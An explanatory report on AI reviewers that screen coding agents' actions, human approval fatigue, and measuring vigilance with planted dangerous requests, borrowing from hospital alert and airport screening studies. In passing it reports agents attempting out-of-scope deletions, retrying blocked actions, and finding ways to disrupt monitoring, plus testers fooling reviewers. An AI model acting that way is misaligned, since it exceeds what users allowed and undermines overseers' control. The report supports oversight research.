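Cursor's reviewer, the default for new users, can open project files, so it can check what a script contains before letting the agent run it. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures are evidence that the reviewer is convenient, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of harmful actions it catches, so we can't tell from them how well it protects users.

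### What if the user never stated the limit?

All of these results come from companies testing their own products. An independent test found much higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or canceling jobs. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. The AI reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions.

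The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say that this meant only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved the deletion.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which owner, environment and part of the software the agent could touch. The reviewers judged the same actions again, with and without this sentence.

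| | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in blocked actions for Codex could be due to chance. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so the extra sentence also helped the agents stay within scope before any review.

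The high miss rates are not a fair estimate for ordinary use, because the tasks made it hard to tell what the user wanted and the answer key relied on rules that a reviewer could not have known. Yang and colleagues also had Codex request approval for changes inside its sandbox, which it normally makes without review. But real users also leave out details about what they want. They often know whose files they mean, so asking them could provide information that no reviewer has.

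### Would a reviewer stop more harmful actions than a person?

How many harmful actions are stopped depends on who makes the final decision. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they decided on every action, and auto mode caught 83% of real overreaches.

| Arrangement | Stopped out of ten |
|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 6.0 |
| The reviewer decides, and its block is final | 8.3 |
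| The reviewer flags actions, and a person refuses 59.6% of the harmful ones | 4.9 |
| The same, but the person refuses 72% | 6.0 |
| The same, but the person refuses 90% | 7.5 |

An AI reviewer whose blocks are final stops about two more harmful actions than the person does. If it only passes flagged actions to a person, a harmful action can get through because the reviewer misses it or the person approves it. The person would then have to refuse more than 72% of the harmful actions they see (59.6 ÷ 83) for this arrangement to stop more of them than a person who decides on everything.

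People might reach 72% if fewer requests made them more careful, but the evidence for this is weak. Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when a model had removed most of the harmless requests. Even if a reviewer kept Anthropic's testers as alert as they were at the start of a session, the testers would stop 1.4 of every ten harmful actions (0.83 × 17%), the same number as without a reviewer, but they would have far fewer requests to answer.

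Most flagged actions could also be harmless. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, then at auto mode's rates 10,000 actions would produce about 48 blocks, and only eight would be correct. A wrongful block does little harm because the agent can try another approach. A person who received all 48 as approval requests would be right to approve five out of six, and might learn to approve the rest as well.

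These inputs come from different tests. Yan's participants judged fairly mild overreach in a simulation, while the 83% comes from 52 real incidents at Anthropic. A different catch rate could reverse the result. In the original runs by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's reviewer stopped 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions. At that rate it would stop fewer than five of ten, and a person who saw only the flagged actions could not catch the rest.

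Existing products combine these arrangements. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Claude Code's hard denies are closer to final, since to get past one the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Does the user lose control?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that an AI reviewer can't replace users, because only users know what they want. Requests are often imprecise, and even a perfect model can't supply information the user left out. Results from Yang and colleagues support this. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed review, which the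 product treats as a block.

However, users can state limits in the task itself instead of answering requests one at a time, and doing so made a large difference in the same tests. Claude Code also lets them list trusted systems, add rules about what to block, and make exceptions. Setting limits in advance takes effort, and people may not think of one until an agent has crossed it.

### Can the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake?

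A second model provides less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. The companies try to prevent this by giving the reviewer a different job and different information. OpenAI argues that an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

Even so, both models may lack the same information. The command `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but its effect depends on a file in the project, which could make it delete the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A model then compares the result with the user's request, and Caper keeps or undoes the changes.

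The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged files, and on 102 harmless versions with identical requests and commands. When the reviewing model had only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked a command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it had a report of the command's effects, the rate of harm fell to 7.8% and the rate of mistaken blocks fell to 1.0%.

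On a separate set of 682 tasks with various dangers, 10.0% ended in harm when Caper replaced Claude Code's own reviewer, compared with 14.8% in auto mode. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they did not test the product that Anthropic sells. They also switched off outside network access, because Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent email.

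A person who read only `make clean` would have the same blind spot. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. People were therefore least likely to catch the commands that the reviewer missed, so asking them to approve every command would have added little.

### Can anyone rely on a reviewer that changes its mind?

A reviewer may give different answers about the same action. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Gomes and McPeak repeated test cases to check for this problem in Cursor. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear and tightened them.

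A reviewer's inconsistency matters more when an agent can retry a blocked action. If a reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions and each decision were independent, an agent that tried the same harmful action up to three times would get it through 43% of the time. Real decisions are probably not independent, since the reviewer receives much the same information each time. Still, the risk from retries is a good reason to stop an agent after repeated blocks. Codex also tells a blocked agent not to seek the same result by another route.

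Testers have misled both OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI reviewers into approving actions they should have blocked. OpenAI says it doesn't expect such systems to ever offer firm guarantees. An agent may also interfere with the checks on it. In October 2026, OpenAI revised one of its review checks after two internal tasks exposed ways for coding agents to disrupt monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

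A model's inconsistency doesn't justify returning to manual approval, because people are inconsistent too, as the decline among Anthropic's testers shows. A sandbox is the better way to enforce any limit that must always hold. Even a hard deny is less certain, because the model first has to recognize that the action falls in the forbidden category.

### Will people trust the reviewer too much?

A user who seldom hears from the reviewer may assume that everything the agent does is safe, and give it longer or riskier tasks. In the ten-action comparison, the reviewer misses 1.7 harmful actions and the person misses about four. If those tasks led the agent to attempt 2.4 times as many harmful actions, the reviewer would also miss about four.

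Users seem to get more work done with auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, though this doesn't show whether the work is riskier. It also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

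That is some evidence against the worry, but the comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged. If auto mode sessions are flagged more often, their overall rate of harm could be just as high. Users who approve actions by hand may also be doing more dangerous work.

Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To do that, they have to notice when a task becomes high-stakes, even though the agent is running without asking them anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that people can't judge how far to trust a check they never see. When the reviewer lets an action through, the user sees the same thing whether the action was safe or the reviewer missed a danger.

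## How can you test whether a prompt still protects?

A company that wants to test its approval requests usually has only a record of clicks. The approval rate in that record is a poor measure of whether the requests work, because it depends mostly on what the agent proposes. A useful test has to measure how often people stop the dangerous actions they see.

Hospital researchers rarely measure this either. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors. Twelve reported how many alerts appeared and ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Only one gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue was present, and that rule used only the number of alerts. Because that number is a suspected cause of fatigue, a hospital that uses it as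 the measure will record less fatigue whenever it removes alerts, even if doctors pay no more attention to those that remain.

### Measuring a decline from a baseline

Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences on how people respond. Overriding an alert can be an appropriate response, so the measure doesn't penalize doctors for dismissing useless ones. Requiring the fall to last helps rule out temporary causes such as a busy season. They call the proposal hypothetical, and it still needs testing.

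This measure needs a baseline from before people tired of the alerts, and a hospital that has used the same software for years may not have one. The measure can also hide a complete loss of protection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts warrant a change to the order. A doctor who acts on 40 of them and overrides everything else responds appropriately 99% of the time. If the doctor later overrides every alert, the figure falls only to 95%. A hospital should calculate the rate separately for the alerts that warrant a change.

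Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similarly high for every type, people may have stopped telling alerts apart, which points to fatigue. If the rates differ, the problem is more likely to lie with particular alerts. In one outpatient study they cite, interaction alerts were not the type overridden most often, but their overrides were the most likely to be inappropriate. Doctors may have underestimated those alerts. If so, making their severity clearer would help more than filtering them, which could remove warnings that patients need.

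By this test, the prescribers in Boston's intensive care units did not have general alert fatigue, since they overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts about risks to older patients. The comparison is a useful first check, but it can mislead. If most alerts of every type are irrelevant, doctors will override most of them even when they read each one carefully.

### Planting dangerous requests

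Really dangerous requests from an AI agent are probably too rare to give a reliable catch rate, and a company may not know which requests were dangerous. It can solve both problems by having the software occasionally show the user a request for an unsafe action that cannot run, and record whether the user refuses it. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code testers worked this way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

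A planted unsafe request should look like the agent's real ones and fit the task. If the screen doesn't show what the command would do, a wrong answer reflects the display more than the person's attention. The software must also keep the planted request out of the agent's record, or the agent may act on the approval. The test needs some unusual but safe requests too, because otherwise someone who refuses everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

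Some planted requests should follow a long run of harmless ones, since Anthropic's testers did worst late in a session. An attacker could exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue.

Companies could test a whole chain of reviewers the same way. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. Their organization, Apollo Research, has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI reviewers with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues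 report that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review flagged records.

### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports have run tests like this for at least two decades. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

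*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation above average had about 46% higher odds of catching a real item, which would raise 79% to about 85%.

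The scores therefore give some indication of how well screeners find real objects, although an earlier study found a modest link in one data set and none in another. But they overstate real performance. Screeners caught more fake threats than real items, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener will stop 90% of real threats.

One reason may be that some fake threats look fake. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found flaws like these in about one image in six. They showed 83 screeners a sample of 600 images and estimated that removing the odd angles would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted approval requests may be easier to spot than these images, for example if they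 name a folder that doesn't exist in the user's project.

Planted targets also helped people find real ones in Becker and colleagues' letter searches. Their later experiments suggest that this works by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

However, people who expect more targets may also report more that aren't there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this with a simulation of cancer screening. In one arrangement, two people searched every image. In the other, only one person did, and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when they saw the extra images, and 13.5 seconds when they didn't. With the extra images, they found more of the real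 targets but probably also raised more false alarms. A second experiment with more realistic images had a similar result. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that people got better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

This trade-off may suit approval requests better than cancer screening. A needless refusal often does little harm, whereas a false alarm in screening can put a healthy woman through anxiety and further tests.

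### How many planted requests are enough?

If a user refuses 12 of 20 planted requests, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Planting more requests narrows that range.

| Planted | Refused | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
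| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a person rarely misses dangerous requests. Someone who misses 10% of them still has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰), so a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. As a rule of thumb, if a person catches all *n* planted requests, their miss rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 planted requests.

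Detecting the decline that Ray and colleagues want to measure also takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a company would need about 80 planted requests in the baseline period and another 80 later.

Comparing individuals is harder still. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took an average of 214 fake threats per screener. The number rose over the four years as more screeners approached a perfect score and became harder to tell apart. If 2.9% of an agent's requests were planted, the same rate as at this airport, a user would have to answer about 7,400 requests to see 214 planted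 ones.

A company can estimate the catch rate for a whole group much sooner by testing many people once each. Anthropic planted one request for each of its 1,053 testers, and 13.6% refused it, which gives an interval of about 12% to 16% for the group. This is almost no help in estimating any one tester's catch rate. If a company instead combines several answers from each person, the intervals in the table will be too narrow, because one careless user can account for many of the misses.

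A test can't show how users respond to dangers it leaves out, however large the sample. A user who refuses 300 planted deletions might still approve a request that leaks a password.

### What do the weaker signals show?

Companies already collect other signs of inattention that are easier to gather but harder to interpret, such as how long people take to answer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019), Elias, Peterson and colleagues timed 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts for hospital inpatients in under three seconds. After the clinics introduced an alert about high blood pressure, the median time spent on it fell from ten seconds to six by the third month.

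That may reflect waning attention, but people also read familiar messages faster. Elias and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have understood the alerts they closed so quickly. Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient safety alerts and 2.6 seconds on the others. But the safety alerts were rarer and more often required typing or a changed order, so the extra time may not have gone into thinking about the danger.

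Changes in one person's behavior may be more informative than a fixed limit on review time, such as three seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether someone's review time falls while their approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise when the agent's actions become more complex. They also suggest checking whether the person asks for more information when the stakes rise. They have not tested these proposals.

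People's ratings of their own checking may help in the same way. After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, on a five-point scale. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on average, for the task where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because those who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably check more.

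A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, a perfectly careful user has a 95% chance of approving the next 50. Even a user who refuses 3% of requests has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row. A run is more suspicious if it includes an action that this user normally questions, or if the user takes the same two seconds to answer every request.

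Once a user chooses "always allow", prompts no longer protect them from the actions it covers, whatever their reason. A company should therefore track how much these permissions cover, but they are poor evidence of fatigue, because a user may sensibly grant one for a harmless command. Timing may help distinguish fatigue from a sensible choice, since a broad permission granted after dozens of similar requests is more worrying than a narrow one set at the start.

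Later reversals come closer to showing actual mistakes. Hospitals use them to detect orders entered for the wrong patient. Their software flags an order if a clinician cancels it within ten minutes and enters the same order for another patient within the next ten. According to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, about 76% of flagged orders are real errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (2026) extends the method to other mistakes, such as a wrong dose. It cites a study in which 66% of drug orders canceled within 45 minutes were errors, though the share was considerably lower for those canceled after 30 minutes.

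A coding agent's developer could similarly count how often users approve a change and undo it within minutes. But this count includes only mistakes that the user notices and can reverse. Someone who approves everything and never checks the result would have a count of zero, and so would someone whose only mistake was to leak a password. The count could also rise because users are checking the agent's work more carefully.

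### What do planted tests cost?

Adding 30 planted requests to 1,000 real ones would take a user only four more minutes, at eight seconds per request. The larger problem is that a user may approve an alarming request on the assumption that it is another test. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, about 97% of the dangerous-looking requests a user sees will be fake, and the user may notice. Refusing has to be the right answer whether the request is real or planted, so users should know that approving a planted one counts as a miss.

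People can also misunderstand the feedback they get after answering. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests with real objects, because screeners who see threats only as fake images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system added no fake image. An agent's user could make the same mistake if told only that a request was not a test.

Planted requests may also damage trust. A user who doesn't know about the tests may conclude that the agent is dangerous, or resent the deception after finding out. Airports avoid that resentment by telling screeners that some threats will be fake, but not when they will appear. But people who suspect a test behave differently, and Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. Tests can also understate it, as may have happened with Anthropic's testers, who had little to lose.

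At work, the tests are a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to evaluate staff, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their scores. Screeners may also recognize images they have seen before, which could explain part of the rise in scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. An employer who disciplined someone for refusing only 12 of 20 planted requests would be relying on a result that could easily be due to chance.

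The right number of planted requests depends on the purpose of the test. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets fades within a few dozen trials, so a company that wants planted requests to keep users alert must keep planting them. Its results will then show how people behave when they expect dangerous requests. To learn how users behave when they aren't expecting any, the company should plant very few and spread them over many users.
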